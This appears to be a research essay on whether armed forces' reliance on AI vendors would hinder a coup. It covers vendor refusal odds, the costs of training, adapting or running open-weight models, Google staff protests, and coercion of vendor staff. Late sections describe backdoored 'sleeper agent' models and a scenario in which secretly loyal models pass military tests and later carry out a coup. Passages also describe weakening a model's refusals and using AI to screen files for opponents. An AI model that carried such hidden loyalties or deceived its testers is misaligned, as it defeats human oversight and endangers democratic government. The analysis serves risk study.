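That willingness is the part of the episode least applicable to a coup. The Pentagon could offer rival firms a legal contract, years of future business and the president's goodwill. Officers who had just arrested the president could offer money, but a firm that accepted it might be committing a crime and would expect prosecution if the coup failed. OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon is therefore very little evidence of how it would respond to a general leading a coup.

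The government's other means of pressure also depended on its being the lawful government. Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days because the president had told them to. Contractors worried about the ban because they wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon. The appeals court deferred to a defence secretary whose authority to speak for the military was undisputed. A faction in the first days of a coup would lack these means of pressure, though it might threaten the vendor's employees with violence instead.

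A vendor that resisted a faction would also lose some of the protections Anthropic had. Anthropic criticised the government openly throughout the dispute, and it won an injunction 17 days after it sued. Former judges, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it, although OpenAI and Google were taking over its work. A faction that controlled the capital could close the courts and arrest the vendor's executives. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for months and survived, but it did so in a country where judges could overrule the defence secretary.

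All of these differences are smaller if the person seizing power is the sitting head of state, who already has the legal powers that the government used in 2026. The dispute is a much better guide to that kind of coup, and it suggests that one vendor's refusal would inconvenience the head of state for several months while rival vendors took over the work.

### Four model vendors and one integrator

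Hegseth's remark about "many other vendors" raises a problem that simple arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose a faction has lost its model and asks four vendors for a replacement, and each vendor independently has a 0.2 chance of helping. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

If each of the four vendors independently has a 0.8 chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The faction therefore has about a 0.59 chance of finding at least one that helps, even though each is likely to refuse. With a single vendor, that chance would be 0.2. To keep it that low with four, each vendor's chance of helping would have to be only about 0.05.

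The faction's chance falls if it also needs a firm that has no substitute. Suppose the model is useless without an integrator's platform, only one company can supply that platform, and that company, like each vendor, would help with probability 0.2. The faction's chance of getting both then falls from 0.59 to 0.59 × 0.2, or about 0.12. In general, if each of *n* vendors would help with probability *p* and the sole integrator with probability *q*, the faction's chance is (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) × *q*.

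| Interchangeable model vendors | Chance that at least one helps | Chance that the sole integrator helps as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

The chance in the last column cannot exceed 0.2, however many model vendors there are, because the faction always needs the integrator. A second integrator able to replace the first would raise the chance more than any number of extra model vendors. With four model vendors, it would raise the chance from 0.12 to 0.21.

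The Pentagon protected itself against a repeat of the Anthropic dispute by signing up several vendors. The same step would give a future faction trying to seize power more firms to ask for help. On these assumptions, most of the remaining restraint comes from the one integrator that is hard to replace.

The vendors' decisions are probably not independent, and assuming they are could make the estimate too high or too low. The vendors would hear the same news and the same appeals from the lawful government, so they might well make the same choice. If all four always decided alike, the chance that at least one would help falls from 0.59 to 0.2. Competition has the opposite effect, because each firm that refuses leaves more business for the next. In the extreme case where no two firms would help at once, the chance rises to 0.8. The integrator might also follow the vendors. If it helped in exactly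 the cases where they all did, needing its help would add no protection, and the faction's chance would be 0.2 instead of 0.12.

The calculation also holds only if the faction needs a vendor's help. Copies of several models are already on the classified networks, and while they run, the chance of having a usable model is close to 1 whatever the vendors decide, so the faction needs only the integrator's help. If the installed platform could also run for a few days without Palantir's engineers, no vendor's refusal would hinder the faction until those days were over.

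## Could armed forces build their own models or use open-weight ones?

A faction that no vendor will serve, and that cannot reach a stored model, might still be able to train a model from scratch, adapt an open-weight model, or run one unchanged. If any of these works, the last premise of the dependence argument, that no substitute is available, is false. Training a frontier model takes a large institution and tens of thousands of chips, while running an existing open-weight model takes one expensive computer.

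### Training a model from nothing

Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run by working out how many hours of chip time it needs and multiplying by the rental price:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, if the chips averaged 40 per cent of that speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million. A cluster of 30,000 chips would finish it in 14 weeks.

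That sum would have paid to train a model near the frontier in early 2025. xAI's Grok-3, released that February, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and about 30 notable models should have passed that mark by the start of 2027. The final training run also accounts for less than half of what developers spend on research computing, because they pay for many experiments first.

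A rich country's defence ministry that wanted to build its own model would find researchers and chips harder to get than money. It would have to hire the researchers away from AI firms, and the Pentagon's own AI chief says he lacks computing capacity. Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models, had roughly 300 employees when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to The Decoder. A ministry that started without such a team would probably need more than a year to build a model.

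A small faction could not train such a model, because the run described above would take 250 years on 32 rented H100s. Plotters inside a ministry could not hide 30,000 chips from the people who approve its budget and supply its electricity, but they might take over an official programme. A ministry that trains its own models has no vendor that could refuse its requests, and the few people who control the training could give the model a secret loyalty.

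### Adapting an open-weight model

Most of the cost of building a model comes from pretraining, when it learns from huge amounts of text. The developer then improves it with further training, often reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can skip pretraining and start with the further training.

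*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed figure of about $294,000 for the computing used in DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on 500 chips. Kimi K3 uses nearly three times as many weights at each step as R1, so the same amount of reinforcement learning might cost around $800,000.

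A larger effort can improve an existing model a good deal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. It came out 99 days after K3 with no new pretraining, and its score on a widely used index rose from about 44 to 55, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). Moonshot had built K3 itself, so an armed force working with someone else's model should expect slower progress.

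A defence ministry could teach an open-weight model new skills with a few dozen specialists. A faction would struggle, since it would need engineers it trusted, suitable practice tasks and hundreds of chips for weeks. Its best chance would be to disguise the work as an official project, because teaching a model an army's doctrine and acronyms looks innocent. Weakening a model's refusals is a much smaller job, since it only changes existing behaviour. An engineer with access to a suitable machine might do it without anyone outside the team noticing.

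### Running one unchanged

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,561 gigabytes as Moonshot distributes them, so they fit on a two-terabyte portable drive. An ordinary gigabit connection can download them in under four hours. The guide *Kimi K3* from vLLM, a free software project for running models, lists eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips as the minimum and advises using several machines for heavy traffic. The hosting firm Featherless AI mentions $740,000 of hardware. Northflank, another hosting firm, says Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for large-scale service.

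Older chips also work. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s in July 2026, although the official guide does not list them. The model was answering questions eleven minutes after the software started. The rental cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for 30 days. Hyperstack has an interest in making this look easy, and its engineers had done similar work before, but a competent administrator could probably repeat it within days.

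One machine can do a lot of clerical work. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that an Nvidia B300 chip running the model processed 6,083 tokens, or fragments of words, a second, at a cost of $0.10 per million. If a new regime wanted to search a million personnel files of 5,000 tokens each for likely opponents, one machine with eight B300s would finish in little more than a day at that rate, for about $500. SemiAnalysis measured coding work, so unfamiliar files might take several times longer, but even a week would be fast enough to be useful.

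A small faction could do all this without attracting much attention. Downloading a model is ordinary, and nobody has to explain why they did it. Renting the chips is riskier because it leaves a record of the customer account and payment, and the cloud firm could close the account. Plotters who bought their own machine would avoid that risk. To install the model on a military network, they would need help from an administrator there.

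The table sets out what each approach requires. The staff and time figures are rough estimates, except where they come from the cases above.

| | Training from nothing | Adapting an open-weight model | Running one unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000 H100s to match early 2025; more now | Hundreds | 8 new ones or 32 older ones; 64 or more for heavy use |
| Money | $140 million for the final run, and several times that overall | $300,000 to several million | About $740,000 to buy, or $64 an hour to rent |
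| Staff | Hundreds | A handful to several dozen | One or two for a small group |
| Time | More than a year | Weeks to a few months | Hours to days |
| Could a rich defence ministry do it? | Yes, if it could find the chips and researchers | Yes | Yes |
| Could a small faction do it unnoticed? | No | Only under cover of an official project | Yes, with a skilled administrator |

### What American forces have tried

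US forces have run open-weight models themselves, using small teams to serve many users. The Air Force Research Laboratory launched the chatbot NIPRGPT in June 2024 for unclassified work. Nordot reported that the laboratory was hosting open-source models on its own computers, not training any. The Air Force never named the models, but they later reportedly included customised versions of two closed models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

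About 700,000 people across the Pentagon used NIPRGPT before the Air Force closed it on 31 December 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. The Army had blocked it from its networks that April over security and data handling, and some AI companies had complained that the Air Force was wasting money by building what it could buy. Poor performance does not seem to have been the reason for the closure, since one defence official considered NIPRGPT more capable than the early GenAI.mil, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. The closure was abrupt, and the Air Force gave users no tool for exporting their work, DefenseScoop reported.

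The Army's CamoGPT has lasted longer. Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, describes a team of eight that runs it for 75,000 users on an unclassified network and on SIPRNet, which carries secret data. One of the engineers told her that the team hosted open models from Meta, Google and Mistral and did not train any itself, although it eventually wanted an Army-specific model. So in 2025 the Army was already running, on a secret network, models that their makers could neither observe nor switch off.

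After GenAI.mil appeared, the Army said it would keep CamoGPT as a research platform, a smaller role than before. A separate Army service offered more than 23 models from industry. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) adds that the Marine Corps was moving away from its older tools while the Coast Guard kept improving its own, Ask Hamilton. The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) is also retiring GAMECHANGER, an in-house search engine for more than 50,000 policy documents, and moving its data into GenAI.mil, starting with Google's Gemini.

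These decisions made the forces more dependent on vendors than they needed to be. An army that has closed its own system can start one again, but this will take longer if the people who ran it have left.

The Pentagon then partly reversed course. In May 2026 it reached agreements for classified networks with eight firms, including two developers of open models, NVIDIA and the start-up Reflection. NVIDIA's agreement covers its Nemotron models, according to To Vima. Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department" and presented it as a way to diversify supply, in remarks quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The eight people running CamoGPT were already working with open models, but such work now had the backing of the department's leaders.

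Open models also appeal to the Pentagon because its engineers can inspect and modify them, as TechSpot points out. A faction that captured those engineers would be able to do the same. The agreements are "for lawful operational use", according to a press release quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), but that is a contract term, and a developer cannot take back published weights if the term is broken.

### How far open models trail closed ones

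The best open-weight models are now about three months behind the best closed ones on one broad measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored models on an index that combines many tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

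Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is the best American open model on this index. It scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. In late October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a European alternative with a trillion parameters, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (The Next Web, 2026). Parameters are weights, and Large 4 has a little over a third as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it should need correspondingly less memory.

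Other measures show a larger gap. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, so those scores may make open models look better than they are.

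The gap also varies by type of work. On a test of realistic command-line tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5. On a test that requires rebuilding whole programs, it scored 31.5 against 65.0 for a commercial rival, according to a Korean summary, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). It also did less well with real users, coming first among open models but thirteenth overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave AI agents long tasks (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

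Three months, or even ten, is a short time in military procurement. Security testing also delays new versions of closed models on military networks, so a faction that downloads a recent open model may lag behind loyal officers by even less.

### Whether a weaker model would be enough

A defender of the dependence argument can reply that second-best AI is not enough to seize a country. Whether that is true depends on the task, as it does with an ageing stored model. Second-best AI may be good enough for tasks with a fixed standard, such as sorting files, but not for contests with an opponent, such as breaking into a network.

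Open models are already good enough for many fixed tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that for tasks of under eight hours, either an open or a closed model is adequate, though Mozilla campaigns for open software and so is not neutral. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) is more cautious about open models' long-run prospects, but also predicts that they will take a growing share of repetitive automation. Much of the surveillance and administration that a new regime needs is repetitive.

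Ergo's weaker results would matter a lot to a faction that wanted AI to run a ministry unattended, because failures compound across tasks. Suppose a job consists of five tasks that must all succeed, their outcomes are independent, and nobody checks the work. If each task succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). At 65 per cent a task, it succeeds only 12 per cent of the time.

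If a person can tell a good result from a bad one and the weaker model tries each task twice, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.35², or 88 per cent, slightly better than the stronger model's single attempt. Two attempts with Ergo would still cost about a fifth of one with Opus 5.5. The calculation overstates the benefit of a second attempt if the weaker model tends to fail both times for the same reason. But it suggests that human checking can make up for much of the gap between the models. A faction with a few hundred loyal clerks could therefore make do with an open model, while one that hoped to replace the clerks might not.

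Falling prices will keep making it easier to use AI for work that requires only a fixed level of performance. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If that continued, the $500 job of sorting a million files would cost about $38 after one year and $3 after two. The estimate is based on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, so the price of administrative work may be falling at a different rate. A faction would also benefit only to the extent that developers kept publishing better or smaller open models.

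Cheaper AI does not help a faction in a contest, because its opponents get the same savings and may also have better models. This is clearest in cyber operations, where open models are further behind than in most other fields. Moonshot widened the gap on purpose by removing cyber security material from part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent.

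A model that scores 81 per cent on such a test is still dangerous, and an attacker doesn't always need the best one. Researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into attacks that worked with a single click, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Plotters who attacked first, at a moment they chose, could do serious damage with such a tool, but they would have more trouble defending their own networks over the following months.

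The reply therefore holds if a faction must win a long technical contest or wants AI to replace people, but it is weak if officers want help with planning and paperwork while soldiers carry out the coup in the usual way.

### Hidden behaviour in foreign weights

The strongest open model is Chinese, and an army might reasonably hesitate to install it. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) said that NIPRGPT had never loaded "nation state actor LLMs", meaning language models from hostile states, and that a military team had tested the models it used by attacking them.

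Testing may miss a behaviour that appears only in response to a specific trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A foreign developer could in principle train a model to respond to a similar trigger, such as a word, a date or the name of a military unit. People who only inspected the weights would see billions of numbers with no obvious meaning.

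An air-gapped network would stop such a model from sending secrets out, but not from writing faulty code or giving bad advice. A defence ministry that expects to use a model for years has good reason to refuse that risk, but plotters who already face execution or life in prison if they fail might accept it, especially if they only wanted the model to sort files whose contents they could check. They could also avoid Chinese weights by choosing Ergo, Nemotron or Mistral Large 4. On Raschka's figures, choosing Ergo over Kimi would put them about three months further behind.

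### What vendors would still control

Armed forces that replaced a vendor's model would still need the software and cloud services around it. Fortune (2026) explains that Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the platforms and cloud that hosted Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. An open model in its place would still need that software to access military data. Plotters could work from copies of files on their own machine, but the copies would start to go out of date at once, while Maven's map is updated as events happen.

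Computing power also limits what a faction can do with an open-weight model. Eight chips are enough to sort files or advise a few dozen officers, but replacing an army staff or a ministry would take the kind of data centres that private firms mostly own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and estimates that OpenAI alone was using more than a tenth of it at the end of 2025. A faction that seized a data centre would still need people willing and able to operate it.

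CamoGPT's team had only eight people. The technical lead and all four software developers were contractors, and the other three members were soldiers, including a data engineer and a data analyst. If the contractors refused to help a coup, the soldiers might keep an installed model running, but the three of them would have to do the work of a whole software team.

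## Would vendors resist a military faction, join it or be forced to help?

The fourth premise of the dependence argument is that vendors would refuse to help a military faction. No AI company is known to have faced that choice, so the evidence comes from criminal law, company finances, and how managers and staff have responded to lawful military work.

A firm might also wait. Executives, like Singh's officers, would want to see which side was winning, because the winners will remember who helped the losers. If the firm hosts its model, it keeps serving both sides while it waits. If it has already delivered a copy of the model, whoever controls the computers can keep using it. A vendor can therefore help plotters in the first hours without favouring them.

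### What a firm would lose by helping

Under US federal law, anyone who assists a rebellion can go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum for conspiring to overthrow the government by force is twenty years, and for treason it is death. These crimes require some knowledge of what is happening, so an engineer who keeps a server running for officers he believes to be loyal has committed none of them, although a court can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The law therefore gives a firm a strong reason to stop helping once it learns of a coup, but much less reason to check whether one is under way.

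Withdrawing service too early is also risky. If executives mistook a lawful emergency deployment for a coup and cut off a military command's access, the company would break its contract and might endanger troops. Under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, the Pentagon can also treat a vendor that openly refuses to allow a particular use as a supply chain risk. A careful company lawyer would want proof before acting, which would take time to get.

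A sitting president seizing power could offer companies legal protection that rebel officers could not. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages and penalties for obeying an order issued under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

Most AI companies would also have little to gain financially. Government work brings in about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to the company's stock-market filing, cited in *The Charter* (Herbst, 2026). Anthropic filed in October, after the Pentagon had expelled it, so the share may once have been higher. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. If a coup has an even chance of success, helping pays only if the reward for success exceeds the loss from failure, and a general has little to offer worth more than a business of that size.

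Other vendors depend more on the state. SpaceX gets about a fifth of its revenue from federal agencies, and Palantir got about 42 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from US government customers. New rulers could do more for these firms, but the firms would also lose more if they backed a coup that failed.

Customers and the public can punish a firm too. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon led to staff dissent, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Open support for a coup would cause far more anger than a lawful contract did, especially abroad, where governments might impose sanctions. But the public can only punish help it knows about, and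 a firm that quietly left a stored model running might escape notice until the struggle was over.

### The protest at Google

Employees could in principle stop their firm from helping a military faction, even if its executives wanted to. Google is the best test of their power, because its staff got it to leave Project Maven in 2018 and tried to stop another military deal in 2026.

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Part of their reasoning was close to the fear of AI-enabled coups. They wrote that, as people who worked on AI, they knew "that these systems can centralize power", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff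 Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, but Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was one of many AI and cloud companies supporting national security.

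Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose" and reportedly gives Google no "right to control or veto" what the government does, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

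Plotters could exploit a term like that, because they are serving officers until they act. They could ask for looser filters months in advance, supposedly for an exercise or a cyber mission, and Google would have few contractual grounds to refuse.

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, gave several reasons why staff had less influence than in 2018. Google could say that its rivals had already accepted similar terms, and layoffs had made engineers more cautious. She said the company had also closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists after the Maven protest. She added that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers, which would make a threat to resign less effective.

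Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to influence Google's Pentagon deal through the company's leaders. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes sending Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis passed it on, but the senior policy staff never replied. Turner also wanted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign, and believes that Dean could have stopped the deal. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. He left Google in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), but by then the deal was more than three months old.

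Turner left in June and concluded that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". Others also quit over the company's military work, including René Mayrhofer, a senior security engineer (TechSpot, *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships*). None of these departures is known to have changed the contract.

But Google's staff were protesting against a lawful agreement, and some people who accept a Pentagon contract would refuse to help overthrow the government. In a coup, they might not need to persuade their managers. Pichai could ignore a letter, but a hosted service needs people to maintain it, and a few dozen of the right engineers could stop it by staying at home. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, stopped working on her own the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns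 in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She resigned in October.

### Would staff learn of a plot in time?

Staff can refuse to help with a coup only if they know about it. "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," said one organiser of the Google letter, quoted by AFP. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who left DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deployed its AI, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the interviews.

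Google had not announced the contract internally, so Turner heard about it from a group on the messaging app Signal at 11.45 p.m. In May, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still did not know it existed.

An employee who noticed something might also keep quiet. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation, and that in principle she is not allowed to criticise the company for the rest of her life. Google replied that staff have safe channels for raising concerns and that its policies forbid retaliation.

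Secrecy reduces the number of people who could raise an alarm. Suppose each vendor employee who works with a command has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a plot and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 65 per cent with ten such employees (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 19 per cent with two. The real chance would be lower if the plotters could choose which employees they worked with, or if those employees were all told the same cover story.

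Vendor staff would learn of a coup from the news once it was under way. They would still have time to shut down a service the vendor hosts, but a model stored on the military's own computers would keep running without their help.

### Firms with closer ties to the armed forces

A faction might look for a partner among defence-native firms, which were founded mainly to serve armed forces or security agencies. Examples include Anduril, which builds drones and other autonomous weapons, and Palantir, the integrator behind Maven, which began by selling software to intelligence agencies. Either could be more useful to a faction than another model vendor, since Anduril's weapons need few soldiers and Palantir's platform is hard to replace. If every model vendor refused, such a firm could also run an open-weight model.

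Who controls a firm affects how many people the plotters would have to win over. Three of Palantir's five founders, Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and Stephen Cohen, hold a special class of shares that can together give them just under half of all votes, as long as they keep a minimum stake. If they leaned towards a coup, the board would find it hard to remove them. But founder control is common in technology, and employees can still have influence under it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes at Google's parent company, yet employees were able to end Google's work on Maven.

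Some executives also have personal ties to the forces. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. Plotters could use such connections to approach a vendor quietly, but a loyal officer could just as easily use them to warn one. Reserve officers swear to support the Constitution, so a commission gives an executive one more reason to refuse to help a coup.

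The government became a business partner of Anduril in October 2026. *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will put $3.7 billion into a shipyard and that the Navy has awarded it a contract worth up to $2.9 billion. President Trump said the government would have a stake of about 40 per cent in the yard (Williams, 2026, *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*). The stake is in a new subsidiary, not in Anduril itself, and Herbst found no published terms showing whether it gives the government any control.

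The deal came days after Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, joined Project Meridian, a Pentagon technology effort he leads with Elon Musk and the politician Newt Gingrich. "There's really nothing to see here," the Pentagon said.

These arrangements tie Anduril to whichever government is in office much more closely than to any group of officers. The Navy's payments depend on what the company produces, and the yard will not open until 2030, so Anduril needs the state to function normally for years. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would have more influence over the company than a general would, because his administration could grant or withhold its contracts.

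Luckey told the New York Post that a defence company should not go beyond what "legislators and elected leaders" say about whom it works with (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). Otherwise, in his view, executives would control foreign policy. Karp made a similar argument in a letter published with Palantir's 2020 stock-market filing, writing that the engineers who build software should not also settle society's largest moral questions.

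This position counts against helping a faction, because officers who arrest the president and close Congress have removed the elected leaders whom Luckey wants firms to obey. It offers less protection against an elected president who uses the armed forces to stay in power, since he would still claim to speak for the government. Luckey also told Axios that he would have reacted even more forcefully to Anthropic's refusal than the Pentagon did (*Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, 2026).

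Voting shares, commissions and contracts suggest whom plotters might approach, but not how that person would respond. There is no public sign that any of these firms or their leaders would support a coup.

A faction might also recruit one employee instead of the whole company. An administrator with enough access could copy a model's weights, create accounts or keep a system running after the company ordered it shut down. Davidson and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop even a company's own senior executives. A company could, for example, require two people to approve any access to the weights, so that plotters would need at least two accomplices.

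### Threats to staff and seized data centres

Soldiers could also try to force a vendor to help. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, soldiers made a presenter at the state broadcaster read out their statement at gunpoint. The task took a few minutes, and they could hear whether she was doing it properly. At the satellite operator Türksat, soldiers killed two employees but failed to cut off the broadcasts.

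Most work on an AI system is hard for a captor to check. An engineer can claim that a restart takes a day or that a connection has failed, and soldiers without training cannot tell whether that is true. A commenter on Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) suggested that companies could do something similar to a government by agreeing to its demands and then complying badly. Turner replied that Google's contract leaves little room for this and that he saw nobody in its leadership who would try. But a frightened engineer could work slowly without his leaders' support, and plotters would need a competent engineer of their own to catch him.

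Soldiers could first reach the vendor engineers who work inside military commands. Many of the people who could train or retrain a frontier model work around San Francisco or in London, far from Washington. Distance would protect those in the United States less once a faction controlled the police and could threaten their families, so the danger of coercion would be greater while the faction consolidated power than on the first night of the coup.

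| What soldiers seize | What they might obtain | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers inside a command | Repairs, new accounts, working data connections | New or retrained models |
| A vendor's executives | An order to keep the service running | Staff willing to obey an order given under duress |
| A data centre | Chips, power, and the ability to switch the site off | Passwords and encryption keys held elsewhere |
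| A data centre and its administrators | Possibly a working model | Later versions, unless the developers cooperate |

Soldiers could easily take over a data centre, since its guards are there to stop thieves. They could then cut its power and deny its services to loyal forces. Running it would be harder, because the technicians on site mostly replace parts and look after cooling, while administrators elsewhere control much of the software. If those administrators cancelled the site's passwords in time, and the model weights on its drives were encrypted, the soldiers would have the chips but could not run the vendor's best model. With engineers of their own, they might wipe some machines and install an open-weight model, which would give them computing power for surveillance or administration.

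In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei warns of a similar risk in undemocratic countries that host large data centres, where governments could seize the data centres and use the AI inside them. He worries less about those countries than about countries that develop AI, because seizing a data centre does not enable a government to build better models.

A sitting president can pressure a firm without sending soldiers. According to Herbst, Trump wrote in September 2026 that his administration had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and named Amodei in the same post. A president could also pressure a vendor's suppliers. Amazon and Google, which rent computing power to Anthropic, kept supplying it during its dispute with the Pentagon, but another commenter on *Why I left Google DeepMind* thought Anthropic would soon have had to close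 if they had cut it off.

### When the vendor is the one seizing power

A company that can disable an army by withholding AI could act as a check on that army, but it might also be able to use the army's need for AI to take power itself.

Davidson and colleagues describe how this could happen through a secret loyalty, an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a particular person. A chief executive first replaces his staff with AI systems that obey him, then tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the armed forces install one of these systems. It passes their tests, follows orders for months or years, and then carries out a coup, without anyone but the chief executive needing to know at any stage.

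Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot reach an installed copy of Claude, but that would be little protection against this plan. A secret loyalty is part of the weights, like a trained refusal, so it would be copied with the model and work without any signal from the company. An air-gapped network would also stop loyal people at the vendor from correcting the model, just as it stops a vendor from switching one off in a coup.

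The plan is still far from practical because people do much of the work of building each model, the Pentagon tests new versions, and Claude was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. A secretly loyal language model could mislead analysts today, but it could not defeat the soldiers who guard a parliament. Davidson and colleagues expect these obstacles to weaken as AI takes over more research and military tasks, and they warn that testers may miss a hidden loyalty if the company is technically far ahead of them.

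In "Could a company overpower nations?" (2026), from her blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that every country will come to need AI to defend itself against other people's AI. Several companies now offer models of similar quality, so no single one is indispensable. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in ability. The army and police might then have to rely on one company, because nothing else could protect them from that company's own systems. If the company's AI obeyed its chief executive, she writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole US government.

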